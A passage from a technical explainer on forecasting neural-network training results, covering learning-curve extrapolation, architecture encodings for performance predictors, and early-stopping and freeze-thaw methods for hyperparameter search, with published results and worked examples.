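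Predicting a collapse before it happens is difficult. Naik and colleagues trained a classifier to flag runs that would diverge or finish below a minimum accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it caught 270 of the 289 failures that had not yet happened after five epochs. Most of the 19 it missed had looked like ordinary, moderately good runs until then. Weight growth usually separated failures from successes by the second or third epoch, so it is worth logging even without a predictor.

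Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, took another approach and put collapses into the artificial training data of a prior-fitted network that also takes configurations as input. The share of configurations that can collapse is drawn from between 2% and 60% for each artificial task. A collapse may cover the whole run or begin partway through, and some runs recover. The network performed about as well in hyperparameter tuning as a larger predecessor without these features. But Fredsgaard and colleagues changed the architecture and several parts of the prior at once, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the artificial collapses helped.

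### Noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward, which can vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. A curve fitted under the usual assumption of Gaussian noise bends towards every outlier. If the latest point is an outlier, it can move the forecast a long way, as the 0.81 in the opening example did with a much smaller error. The forecast then swings up and down as new measurements arrive.

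ICICLE's prior draws its noise from a Student-t distribution, which produces large deviations more often than a Gaussian does. Under Gaussian noise, a measurement six standard deviations from the curve has a log-likelihood 18 lower than one on the curve. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is only about 7 lower, so outliers bend the fitted curve less. The prior also rounds scores to a grid, because accuracy on a validation set of 1,000 examples can only change in steps of 0.001. Fredsgaard and colleagues included 42 reinforcement-learning tasks in their evaluation, but they first averaged each curve over ten training seeds, which removes much of the noise in a single run.

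### Sparse logs

A power law has three constants, so it always fits three measurements exactly, leaving no residual from which to estimate the noise. A program that reports the fit error as its uncertainty would then report zero. Domhan's approach avoids this by averaging over many curves, but with so few points its forecast depends heavily on the prior. Logs with large gaps are a problem for LC-PFN because all its training examples were unbroken sequences of measurements.

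Records of past runs can also be sparse, because people logged infrequently or stopped some runs early. Lin and colleagues handle this with expectation-maximisation. It estimates the missing parts of each past curve, including their uncertainty, from the current mean and covariance, then recomputes the mean and covariance from the completed curves, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In their LCBench test, 40% of the past curves broke off at a random point between 20% and 80% of training, and the method still had the lowest errors, although more complete histories gave better forecasts. The test did not simulate real stopping rules, which cut off bad runs more often than good ones. Averaging only the finished curves from a history with such rules would make forecasts for new runs too high.

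## Learning to predict scores from past runs

A curve formula uses only the scores of the run it is forecasting. A regression predictor also uses the configuration, and it learns from finished runs how configurations relate to scores. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect finished runs, with each run's configuration, final score and, if available, training curve.
2. Encode every configuration in the same way, as a list of numbers, a graph or a text.
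3. Set aside whole groups of related runs for testing.
4. Fit a regression model, a function from the encoding to the final score, on the remaining runs.
5. Compare its error on the test groups with simple baselines. If it beats them, apply it to new configurations.

Most hyperparameters are easy to encode. A learning rate is usually encoded as its logarithm, so the step from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. The choice of optimizer is encoded with one column per optimizer, with a 1 for the one used and 0 for the others. Architectures are harder to encode because they differ in size and in how their parts connect.

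### Five ways to write down a network

A small network might send its input through two branches. One applies a 3×3 convolution (which computes each output from a 3×3 patch of its input) and then a 1×1 convolution. The other applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. The network adds the two results to produce its output.

| Encoding | The example network |
|---|---|
| Layer list | 3×3 convolution, 1×1 convolution, max pooling |
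| Adjacency matrix plus operations | 1010 100 01 1; input, 3×3 convolution, 1×1 convolution, max pooling, output |
| Path encoding | 1 for "3×3 convolution, 1×1 convolution", 1 for "max pooling", 0 for 38 other paths |
| Graph for a graph neural network | Five labelled nodes joined by five arrows |
| Plain text | a = Conv3x3(input); b = Conv1x1(a); c = MaxPool(input); output = Add(b, c) |

The layer list suits networks that form a single chain. Here it loses the branches.

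In the adjacency matrix, the nodes are numbered from 1 (input) to 5 (output) in the order shown. Each digit records whether an arrow runs from one node to a later one, starting with the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 1–5. The numbering is partly arbitrary. If the pooling node is 2 and the convolutions are 3 and 4, the digits become 1100 001 10 1, and the predictor has to learn that both strings describe the same network.

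*BANANAS* (2019) avoided this problem by introducing the path encoding, which has one feature for every possible sequence of operations between input and output, so the numbering of the nodes doesn't matter. With three kinds of operation and at most three on a path, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 features. With up to five on a path, as in NAS-Bench-101, there are 364. In *A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), White, Neiswanger and colleagues found that keeping only the 40 features for the shortest paths did not hurt performance.

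Different networks can share a path encoding. For example, a 3×3 convolution that feeds both a 1×1 convolution and a pooling layer produces the same two paths as a network with a separate 3×3 convolution for each branch. In practice, the encoding loses little information about accuracy. In NAS-Bench-101, networks with the same path encoding had an average standard deviation in accuracy of 0.35 points, compared with 5.55 across the whole collection.

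A graph neural network takes the graph directly as input. In *Neural Architecture Performance Prediction Using Graph Neural Networks* (Lukasik, Friede and colleagues, 2020), each node starts with a learned vector for its operation. Each node sends a message along its arrows, forwards and backwards, and updates its vector from the sum of the messages it receives. After one round, the vector for the 1×1 convolution in the example includes information about the 3×3 convolution and the output. After two, it also includes information about the input and the pooling branch. A weighted sum of the node vectors represents the whole network, and a small neural network predicts its accuracy from that sum. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) favours this approach because it recognises renumbered copies of a network without losing the position of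 each operation.

These advantages do not guarantee better predictions. In the encoding study by White and colleagues, a predictor with the path encoding beat one with the adjacency matrix by a wide margin, and also beat a graph network. But when they trained on 1,000 small architectures and searched among 5,000 larger ones, the adjacency matrix did slightly better. The ten architectures chosen with it had an average validation error of 5.89%, against 5.97% with the path encoding. The larger networks contain paths that never occur in the training set, although every possible arrow occurs there. The gap is under a tenth of a percentage point, so it is weak grounds for choosing an encoding.

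### Matching the model to the number of runs

A linear model, a support vector regressor or a Gaussian process is a sensible start when there are a few dozen to a few hundred runs from one search space. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Fitting one exactly requires a covariance for every pair of runs, so 10,000 runs require a matrix of 100 million entries, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

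Boosted trees work well with hundreds to tens of thousands of runs, especially when the configuration mixes numerical and categorical settings. They fit quickly and need little input rescaling. Their predictions are sums of constants learned from the training runs, so the predictions level off outside the range of settings in those runs. Graph networks have more to learn and usually need thousands of runs, unless they have already trained on another search space. These ranges are rules of thumb, and a simple model is worth testing with any number of runs.

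Evidence from very large collections is less clear than it looks. Lukasik and colleagues trained on about 296,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-101. Their graph network had a root-mean-square error of 4.9 points, against 6.1 for the best random forest (an average of many decision trees). But the random forest was a poor baseline, because a constant forecast would have had an error of roughly 5.6, given the collection's standard deviation of 5.55 points. Squaring the errors also gives great weight to the few architectures that trained badly, and the graph network was much more accurate on the good ones.

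### A separate regressor for each epoch

Baker and colleagues predicted scores from both the configuration and the start of the training curve. From the curve, they used the validation scores so far, the changes between successive scores, and the changes in those changes. They described the configuration by the number of layers, the number of weights, and hyperparameters such as the initial learning rate.

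They fitted one support vector regressor for each epoch from which they might forecast. For a 20-epoch run, the regressor for epoch 5 takes five scores and the one for epoch 6 takes six. A support vector regressor ignores errors smaller than a margin and keeps the fitted function as flat as possible. With a nonlinear kernel, its prediction is a weighted sum of the new run's similarities to some of the training runs.

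In the main tests, each regressor learned from 100 randomly chosen runs, saw 25% of each new curve, and predicted the final scores of all the other runs in the collection. Baker and colleagues repeated this ten times. The choice of model mattered little on the MetaQNN collection of image classifiers, where support vector regressors, a random forest and ordinary least squares all had an R² between 0.92 and 0.94. The choice of inputs mattered more:

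| Inputs | MetaQNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, TinyImageNet | LSTMs, Penn Treebank | Cuda-Convnet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Architecture | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Curve and architecture | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On MetaQNN, the early curve alone explained 94% of the variance, while the architecture features alone explained only 27%. On the ResNets, the architecture features alone explained 84%. This is probably because the ResNets differed in depth (14 to 110 layers) and width, which the two counts used as architecture features capture well. The MetaQNN networks also differed in the type and order of their layers, which the counts leave out. Adding the counts to the early curve lowered R² on MetaQNN from 0.94 to 0.84, which shows that extra inputs can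 make predictions worse when there are only 100 examples.

Most of these runs cut the learning rate in steps, which puts smooth curve formulas at a disadvantage. To check whether this explained their support vector regressor's lead, Baker and colleagues retrained 630 of the MetaQNN networks with an exponentially decaying learning rate. Given a quarter of each curve, the regressor had an R² of 0.95, Domhan's mixture of formulas 0.48 and a Bayesian neural network 0.31. The figure for Domhan's mixture excludes a few extreme forecasts; with them included, it was negative. The steps therefore did not explain the regressor's lead. However, the regressor learned from 100 finished runs, whereas Domhan's method fits each curve without using other runs.

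The regressor also took 0.006 seconds to fit and 0.00006 seconds to make each forecast on one processor core, which made it practical for deciding after every epoch whether to stop a run.

### Predicting the whole curve, or skipping it

The Bayesian neural network in that comparison came from Klein, Falkner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks*. It takes a configuration a and a time t and predicts the score at that time, so a single model covers every epoch and can predict the complete curve of a run that has not started. Its most successful version builds the shape of a learning curve into the last layer:

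ŷ(a, t) = μ(a) + w₁(a)·φ₁(t; θ₁(a)) + … + w₅(a)·φ₅(t; θ₅(a))

Here μ(a) is the level the curve approaches, and φ₁ to φ₅ are five curve formulas. The network learns how the level, the weights w and the constants θ depend on the configuration. Domhan's method instead estimates these quantities separately for each curve.

The network also predicts the noise for each configuration. Klein and colleagues trained 40 configurations with ten seeds each and found that the noise differed by orders of magnitude between configurations. They measured the uncertainty in the network itself by sampling many settings of its weights and comparing the resulting predictions.

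They tested the model on four collections of 256 to 4,096 configurations by predicting complete curves for configurations outside the training data. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error over all epochs was 0.007 (a typical error of about 8 accuracy points), compared with 0.008 without the special layer. The layer helped the uncertainty estimates more, raising the average log-likelihood on three of the four collections but lowering it on the fourth.

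An error of 8 points is small enough to rule out hopeless configurations before training, but too large to choose among good ones. Once part of a curve was visible, Klein and colleagues found it hard to beat the baseline of using the last observed value as the prediction, because many configurations quickly came close to their final score. Methods that fitted each curve separately also did better than the network near the end of training. The network did not receive the partial curve as an input, which limited how closely it could follow an individual run.

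*Peephole* (Deng, Yan and Lin, 2017) predicts a network's accuracy without using any of its learning curve. It represents the network as a list of layers, each described by four integers: the type of operation, the width and height of its patch, and a code for the ratio of output channels to input channels. It converts the integers into learned vectors and passes them in layer order through an LSTM, a network that updates a memory as it processes a sequence. A small neural network then predicts the accuracy from the final memory and the number of epochs.

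Deng and colleagues trained their predictor on 844 networks for CIFAR-10 and tested it on 800 others from the same random generator. Kendall's tau was 0.77 and R² was 0.86, against 0.62 and 0.73 for Baker's regressor, which used the start of each learning curve. This is surprising given how much the curve contributed in Baker's own tests. Deng's predictor may have done better because its layer list records the order of operations, which Baker's counts omit. The learning rate also dropped tenfold every 60 epochs, so the early curve may have been a poor guide to later gains.

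Peephole's typical error was still about 3 points. Tau fell to 0.50 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which most of the networks score close to 98%. Each predictor works only for networks that form a chain and are trained on one dataset with one set of training settings.

### Moving to a new search space

A predictor built for one search space needs a new set of finished runs whenever the space changes. Mills, Han and colleagues (2022), in *GENNAPE*, tried to avoid collecting most of these runs by using a common graph format built from basic operations. For example, NAS-Bench-101 treats a convolution, normalisation and activation as one block, and NAS-Bench-201 uses the same three in a different order. GENNAPE gives each operation its own node, so the same predictor can take networks from both as input.

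A graph network first learns to place networks with similar connection patterns close together, which requires no accuracy data. Several small predictors then specialise in different regions of the resulting space. The predicted score for a new network is the average of their outputs, weighted by how close the network is to each region. The complete system averages this score with the outputs of other models, including two that only predict which of a pair of networks is better.

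Mills and colleagues trained GENNAPE on 50,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-101 and tested it on eight other families, five of them public. With no runs from the family being tested, its Spearman correlation was above 0.5 on four of the public families and 0.32 on the fifth, NAS-Bench-301. After further training on 50 runs from each family, it was above 0.85 on all five.

Ranking networks by FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input, gave a correlation of 0.58 on NAS-Bench-301 and 0.79 on a family of ResNets. GENNAPE without new runs scored only 0.32 and 0.51, even though FLOPs are one of its components. FLOPs were useless on NAS-Bench-201, however. An ordinary graph network's correlation on NAS-Bench-301 rose from 0.06 to 0.86 after the same 50 runs, close to GENNAPE's 0.88. Much of the benefit came from the 50 runs, so anyone moving to a new search space should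 plan for a small sample of runs from it.

Three families of networks from industrial use were harder to predict. In one, HiAML, 4,600 networks fall within 2.33 points of accuracy, and many have the same score. GENNAPE's correlation there was 0.43 with no new runs, and further training lowered it.

### Moving to a new dataset

Accuracies on different datasets are not directly comparable, since 80% may be excellent on one and poor on another. Wistuba and Pedapati (2020), in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*, therefore trained a network, LCRankNet, to predict which of two runs on the same dataset will finish higher. It gives each run a number f, and the probability that run i beats run j is

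p = 1/(1 + e^(−(f_i − f_j)))

If f is 1.2 for one run and 0.7 for the other, the difference is 0.5 and the first run has a 62% chance of finishing ahead. Training adjusts f so that these probabilities match the outcomes of finished pairs. The inputs are the partial curve, the list of architecture choices, the hyperparameters and a learned vector for the dataset. (Another predictor, TAPAS, uses a measure of the dataset's difficulty instead.)

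Wistuba and Pedapati trained 200 architectures on each of five image datasets. They held out one dataset at a time, trained LCRankNet on the other four plus five curves from the held-out one, and ranked 50 more runs from it. LCRankNet had the highest Spearman correlation on all five datasets, and its lead was largest when little or none of the curve was visible. The other methods had at most the five curves from the held-out dataset, so the comparison mainly shows the value of data from other datasets. Baker's regressor had by far the smallest squared error, but its rankings varied greatly between repetitions because small changes in its predictions reordered similar runs.

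### Reading architectures as tokens and text

Transformers take sequences of tokens as input, so a transformer can predict a network's accuracy only if the network is first turned into a sequence. *TART* (Yannis He, 2025) makes one token for each operation and each connection, with extra numbers that mark its place in the graph. The predictor was trained on 500 varied architectures with known accuracies on CIFAR-10 and tested on another 500. After 30 epochs, tau was 0.27 with these tokens and 0.21 for a transformer given only the operations.

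The best result, 0.54, came from a larger transformer trained for 300 epochs with no connections in its input. An earlier graph-based predictor scored 0.48. The token version never trained for longer than 30 epochs, so its advantage may not last. For all five transformers, the published tau for accuracy matches the tau for convergence speed to three decimal places. One column is probably a copying error, and the accuracy figures could be the wrong ones.

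Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, instead used a regression language model, which reads a text description and writes a number. Their model reads networks in ONNX, a standard file format that lists every operation and its inputs, so it needs no special encoding for each search space. A pretrained text encoder stays fixed while a second part of the model learns to write the answer as a sign, an exponent and separate digits. For example, 72.5 becomes plus, −1, 7, 2, 5, meaning 725 × 10⁻¹. The same model can therefore predict quantities on very different scales, including the memory use of ordinary programs.

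On five standard search spaces, the language model had an average tau of 0.461, against 0.459 for FLAN, the best earlier predictor, and 0.429 for a graph network. Each space contributed only a few training runs, 16 in three of them and 100 in another. The language model's lead over FLAN is negligible, and each of the three methods was best on at least one space. The language model has a practical advantage because it needs only the file, while FLAN also needs scores computed from the untrained network.

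The drawback of this format is its length, since a typical NAS-Bench-101 architecture takes about 4,100 tokens. Akhauri and colleagues could fit only about 50 solved examples in the prompt of a general model, GPT-5-Thinking, and its rankings were worse than their small trained model's on all four datasets they tried. They leave for future work the task of predicting an entire experiment's outcome from its code.

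*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) applies a similar idea to complete training configurations. Its predictor, NCPL, is a 1.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on public logs to predict how well a language model will perform after pretraining. The logs limit what NCPL can learn because they rarely vary some optimizer settings, try only a few values of others, and cover just two pretraining datasets. They also contain no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

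### Accuracy that comes from neighbouring runs

A regression predictor can do well just by interpolating between runs in the same sweep, unless the test holds out whole sweeps. Suppose three runs in a sweep differ only in learning rate and finish with losses of 3.12, 3.10 and 3.14. A predictor trained on the first and third can average them and forecast 3.13 for the second, an error of 0.03. It has learned the usual loss for this model on this data, not the effect of the learning rate. The same forecast would be off by more than 0.4 for a larger model that finishes near 2.7.

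In one extreme case, a group of fine-tuning runs in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, all 100 test runs came from a single sweep, which also supplied 69 of the 71 training runs. A predictor that copies the most similar past curves had a skill of 0.98. Removing the sweep from the training data left only two runs, and the predictor's mean absolute error was then 0.214, more than twice the last-value baseline's 0.097. Having so little training data explains part of the decline, but the original skill of 0.98 was almost no evidence of how the predictor would perform on a new sweep.

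Baker's regressor and Peephole were each tested on networks drawn at random from the same collection as their training networks, so their scores may not hold for networks outside it. Baker and colleagues partly checked this by training the regressor on ResNets with fewer than 32 layers and testing it on deeper ones, which gave an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for a random split. When Lukasik and colleagues left all graphs with seven nodes, the largest size in NAS-Bench-101, out of training, their graph network's error rose from 4.9 to 5.7 points. Most graphs in NAS-Bench-101 have seven nodes, so this also removed most of the training data.

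Some predictors do generalize to later runs from new contributors. Zhao and colleagues collected 129 such runs. A tree-based regressor trained on the older runs had a skill of 0.76 on the new ones, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN, which uses only the learning curve.

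## Stopping runs early on a forecast

Domhan and colleagues tested a program that records the best final score so far and, at regular intervals, calculates the probability that the current run will finish at or above that score. If the probability is at or below a threshold δ, the program stops the run and starts another configuration. The first run always finishes because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

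Suppose the best score so far is 0.870 and each run lasts 285 epochs. Every 30 epochs, the program forecasts the run's score and stops the run if the probability of beating 0.870 is below δ = 0.05. At epoch 30, the forecast for a new run has a mean of 0.840 and a standard deviation of 0.020. The best score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution exceeds with probability 0.067, so training continues. At epoch 60, the mean is 0.842 and the standard deviation is 0.012. The best score is now 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the probability is 0.010, so the program stops the run, saving 225 epochs. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.020, the probability would have been 0.081 and the run would have continued.

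Baker and colleagues use the same kind of rule with their regressors, which predict a single number without an uncertainty estimate. They estimate the uncertainty for each epoch by leaving out each finished run in turn and measuring the error in its predicted score. For users who want several good models, they suggest comparing the forecast with the n-th best score so far, or with the best score minus a margin.

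### What a 5% threshold guarantees

If the forecast probabilities are accurate, at most 5% of the runs that the rule stops would have set a record by beating the best score at the time. The rule could still stop a large share of the record-setting runs. In a search that tries 100 configurations in random order and finishes them all, the k-th run has a 1 in k chance of setting a record, so the expected number of record-setting runs is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. A rule that stopped 80 runs, each with a 5% chance of setting a record, would lose four record-setting runs on average. Most stopped runs have a much lower chance than that. If the average were 0.5%, the expected loss would be 0.4 runs.

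By the same arithmetic, before any training, each configuration after the twentieth has less than a 5% chance of setting a record. A forecaster based only on this probability would stop them all immediately. Adriaensen and colleagues identified a similar problem with LC-PFN. On an easy task, the best score is soon close to perfect, and LC-PFN's prior gives a very low probability to a better one. They therefore wait for two epochs of scores before the first check.

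Checking a run repeatedly adds no risk if every forecast correctly uses all the scores so far, because each stopped run then had at most a 5% chance of setting a record when it was stopped. Real forecasts have errors, so each extra check adds a chance of stopping a good run by mistake. Suppose that chance is 2% per check for a run that would have set a record. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing the run is 17% over nine checks and 87% over 100. Errors at neighbouring checks are usually similar, so the real figures should be lower.

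Forecasters appear to be overconfident. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) tested stopping rules for fully connected networks on 17 datasets. Two of the rules used forecasts, one from LC-PFN and one from a Bayesian fit of a single curve formula. Raising the certainty required to stop a run from 50% to 95% barely changed the number of training epochs. If the forecasts' uncertainty had been realistic, the higher threshold should have stopped far fewer runs. Even at 95%, the single-formula rule produced worse final models on some datasets.

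A stricter threshold for stopping a run reduces the damage from wrong forecasts. Adriaensen and colleagues tried certainty levels from 90% to 99.9% and found that the higher levels mostly saved less time, with speed-ups of up to twofold, but the savings were more consistent.

### Measured speed-ups

Domhan and colleagues combined their rule with SMAC and TPE, two search algorithms that use the scores of past configurations to choose new ones. Baker and colleagues tested theirs mainly on architecture search.

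| Source | Test | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Domhan and colleagues | Fully connected networks, CIFAR-10 | 40 hours cut to 18 |
| Domhan and colleagues | Fully connected networks, MNIST | 1% error in about 60% of the time |
| Domhan and colleagues | Small convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | About twofold |
| Domhan and colleagues | Large convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | About 8 days instead of more than 20 |
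| Baker and colleagues | Architecture search | Up to sixfold |
| Adriaensen and colleagues | 53 tasks from four collections | Two- to sixfold on 45 tasks |

In tests by Domhan and colleagues, the searches found equally good networks with and without early stopping. The 20-day figure is an estimate because they ran the large search only once, with early stopping on.

Baker and colleagues simulated many of their searches by replaying finished runs in random order. They had to train their regressors on 100 complete runs before they could stop any, but still saved more time than Domhan's method, which can stop runs almost from the start. The saving depended on how much risk they accepted. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, only a threshold equivalent to δ = 0.01 consistently kept the best network, and it gave a 3.4-fold speed-up.

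Adriaensen and colleagues replayed each of their tasks in 40 random orders, with a total budget of 20 full runs. They measured how much sooner LC-PFN reached the final regret of a search without early stopping. Eight tasks fell outside the two- to sixfold speedup range. Five were LCBench tasks with smaller gains, and the other three were the NAS-Bench-201 tasks, where every rule failed because the curves rose late. Requiring 99.9% certainty almost removed the harm on those three. Checking after every epoch worked better on average than checking at four fixed points, and all the forecasts for one search took at most a minute.

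Egele and colleagues found almost the opposite. On most of their datasets, LC-PFN saved hardly any epochs compared with finishing every run, and they suggest that its forecasts were too optimistic. Both studies include fully connected networks on tabular data, so the type of network does not explain the disagreement. Anyone with a few dozen finished runs can replay them to see which result holds for their own curves.

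### Forecasts that replace real scores

SMAC and similar search algorithms need a score for every configuration they try, including those stopped early. For these, Domhan and colleagues use the predicted final error. A biased forecast can therefore do more harm than stopping one good run. If forecasts are too pessimistic for small learning rates, the search algorithm avoids small learning rates, so few of those runs finish and the bias goes uncorrected.

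Baker and colleagues checked for this by rerunning MetaQNN, a search in which a reinforcement-learning agent designs image classifiers and receives each network's accuracy as its reward. When the agent received predicted accuracies for the stopped networks, with δ = 0.01, it kept finding better networks and the search ran 3.8 times as fast. After longer training, the best networks reached just under 93% accuracy, about the same as in the original search. One search with a cautious threshold does not rule out harm from a worse forecaster. Finishing a small random share of the runs that the rule would stop is a simple safeguard, because comparing their real scores with the forecasts shows how biased the forecasts are and how many good runs the rule loses.

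### Patience

The simplest stopping rule that uses no forecast is patience, which ends a run after k epochs without improvement. It takes almost no computation and needs no data from other runs. But it lets a poor run continue as long as its score keeps improving slightly, and it ends a good run that plateaus for k epochs before a learning-rate drop. In Adriaensen's tests on LCBench, small values of k worked best on some tasks and failed on others, whereas LC-PFN was more consistent.

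### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving compares runs at the same epoch. It trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best ones (often the top half or third), trains those for longer, and repeats.

For example, with 27 configurations and a full run length of 27 epochs, all 27 train for one epoch and the best nine continue to epoch 3. The best three of those continue to epoch 9, and the best one trains to epoch 27. The four stages use 27, 18, 18 and 18 epochs, or 81 in total, compared with 729 for training every configuration fully. If each stage has to restart training from the beginning, the total is 108.

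The method assumes that a run behind at a cut will stay behind. Two of the 27 configurations might have these accuracies:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 9 | Epoch 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Slow starter | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

If the ninth-best accuracy after one epoch is 0.50, the slow starter is eliminated at the first cut. If the fast starter then wins, the regret is at least 0.08. Researchers call this preference for fast starters short-horizon bias. Forecasting from the curve alone would not help at epoch 1, because a single score gives no slope. A predictor that also used the configuration might predict the late rise from a small learning rate or a long warmup.

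Hyperband reduces the risk by running successive halving several times with different first cuts. Baker and colleagues reproduce its schedule. If full runs last 27 epochs and each cut keeps a third of the configurations, Hyperband starts 27 configurations with a first cut at epoch 1, 12 with a first cut at epoch 3, and six with a first cut at epoch 9, and trains another four to the end. These 49 configurations use 357 epochs if runs can resume, compared with 1,323 for full training. The slow starter in the table would survive a cut at epoch 9, but only 10 of the 49 configurations are sure to get that far.

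Forecasts can make Hyperband faster. Baker and colleagues predicted each run's score at the next cut and stopped runs that were unlikely to pass it. In simulations with a small image classifier, their method tried the same number of configurations in half the computing time, with about the same final accuracy. Reusing regressors from earlier searches increased the speed-up to as much as sevenfold.

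Ordinary successive halving waits at each cut until every run has reached it. The asynchronous version, ASHA, compares each run with the earlier runs that reached the same epoch and immediately stops or continues it. This keeps many machines busy, but the first decisions are based on very few comparisons.

### When one epoch is enough

An even simpler plan is to train every configuration for one epoch, then finish only the best few. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Egelé, Guyon and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 configurations and three finalists. The plan takes 200 × 1 + 3 × 100 = 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every configuration for 100 epochs. On a naval propulsion dataset, both approaches reached a similar final test error. So did successive halving, Hyperband and curve extrapolation, but they used at least four times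 as many epochs as the one-epoch plan.

The training curves help explain this result. Good and bad configurations had separated after one epoch, but the order within the good group settled only after about five. The plan therefore needs several finalists to find the best one.

In their 2024 study, Egele and colleagues extended the idea to every fixed limit from 1 to 100 epochs, again with three finalists, and compared each method's final score and total epochs over a range of settings. Successive halving and the two forecasting rules rarely scored better than a fixed limit that used the same number of epochs. The single-formula forecaster used about a tenth of the epochs of full training. On several datasets, a one-epoch limit used about half as many epochs as the forecaster, with little or no loss in the final score.

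These experiments sampled configurations from very wide ranges. In the classification tests, learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 10, and about 15% of the configurations failed outright. Many of the rest were probably easy to reject early, so one epoch may be much less informative in a narrow sweep around a good configuration. The amount of training in an epoch also varies. With a batch size of 32, an epoch is 1,750 steps on the study's MNIST training set but 19 on its smallest dataset. For a language model trained on a single pass over its data, one epoch is the whole run.

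The studies still provide a useful baseline, which is to train every candidate for a fixed number of epochs and then fully train only the best few. A stopping rule that cannot beat this baseline is not worth the added complexity, and few of the older evaluations included that comparison.

### Pausing runs instead of discarding them

Freeze-thaw optimisation saves a checkpoint of each unfinished run so that it can be resumed later. A good run paused by mistake is therefore delayed but not necessarily lost. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) introduced the method, which repeatedly chooses between continuing a paused run and starting a new one.

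Their forecaster combines two Gaussian processes. One predicts the final loss from the configuration, so results from one run affect the forecasts for similar configurations. The other describes how each curve approaches its final level, assuming that the loss falls as a mixture of exponential decays with many different rates. Averaging over those rates gives the covariance between a curve's values at times t and t′:

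k(t, t′) = β^α/(t + t′ + β)^α

The constants α and β control how quickly curves settle. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the variance around the final level falls from 1 at time 0 to 0.024 at time 10. The model therefore allows large differences from that level early in training and small ones later.

Separating the two processes also makes the calculation feasible. With N configurations and T measurements of each, the work grows as N³T³ for a single Gaussian process over all the points, and as N³ + T³ + NT² for Swersky's version. For 100 configurations with 100 measurements each, the first expression equals 10¹² and the second 3 × 10⁶.

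Each round has four steps:

1. Select ten paused runs and three new configurations with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the final result would beat the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero.
2. For each of the 13, simulate its next measurement several times, for instance five.
3. Calculate how much each simulated measurement would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
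4. Train the most informative candidate for one more step, then select a new set.

The method worked for simpler models such as logistic regression, though not yet for deep networks, according to Domhan and colleagues.

Later versions replace the Gaussian processes with a prior-fitted network. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) introduced one called FT-PFN and a search method, ifBO, that uses it. Unlike LC-PFN, FT-PFN receives the configurations and partial curves of all the runs so far. It forecasts every candidate in one pass, without refitting when new scores arrive.

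In each round, the method randomly draws a number of epochs to look ahead and a target slightly above the best score so far. It then picks the configuration most likely to exceed that target within that many epochs, and trains it for one step before drawing again. If the best accuracy is 0.90, the target can lie anywhere from 0.90001 to 0.91. Looking a few epochs ahead favours runs that are about to improve, while looking further ahead lets the method pick runs that improve slowly at first.

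FT-PFN accepts at most ten hyperparameters. ICICLE, by Fredsgaard and colleagues, removes this limit by treating the hyperparameters as a set, and the released model handles up to 128. With 8.7% as many weights, it roughly matched FT-PFN on three collections of runs. On 86 image-classification tasks with 33 hyperparameters, its final regret averaged 0.103, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst scores in a task's table. Quick-Tune, a predictor trained on runs from related tasks, averaged 0.133. The advantage was clear only on the group of tasks with the longest time budget, 16 hours. ICICLE did better overall even though it had trained only on artificial curves, so related past runs are not essential for a good freeze-thaw search.

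### Ending the whole search

Even an efficient search eventually gains less than it costs. Most freeze-thaw methods end when they reach a fixed budget, which the user has to guess in advance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, ask the user for a trade-off instead. One version is

U = y − α(b/B)^c

Here y is the best score so far, b is the number of epochs used, B is the maximum, and α and c set the penalty for computation. Users who can't choose α and c can compare pairs of outcomes instead. In simulations, about 30 such comparisons were enough to recover the trade-off between score and computation.

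With α = 0.25, c = 1 and B = 300, a best score of 0.80 after 60 epochs has a utility of 0.75. If the best score after 120 epochs is only 0.82, the utility drops to 0.72. The basic rule divides this drop of 0.03 by the estimated range of possible utilities and stops when the result passes a threshold. If the first score was 0.40, the lowest utility is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the range is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, so the result is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would stop after another 108 epochs without improvement.

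Lee and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on the forecasts, so that it rises when further training is likely to improve the utility and falls towards zero when improvement is unlikely. With the strongest penalty for computation, this change reduced the final regret on the PD1 collection from 8.5% to 1.7% of the utility range. The method also trains its forecaster on runs from other tasks, which reduced regret on PD1 from 0.8% to 0.2% when there was no penalty.

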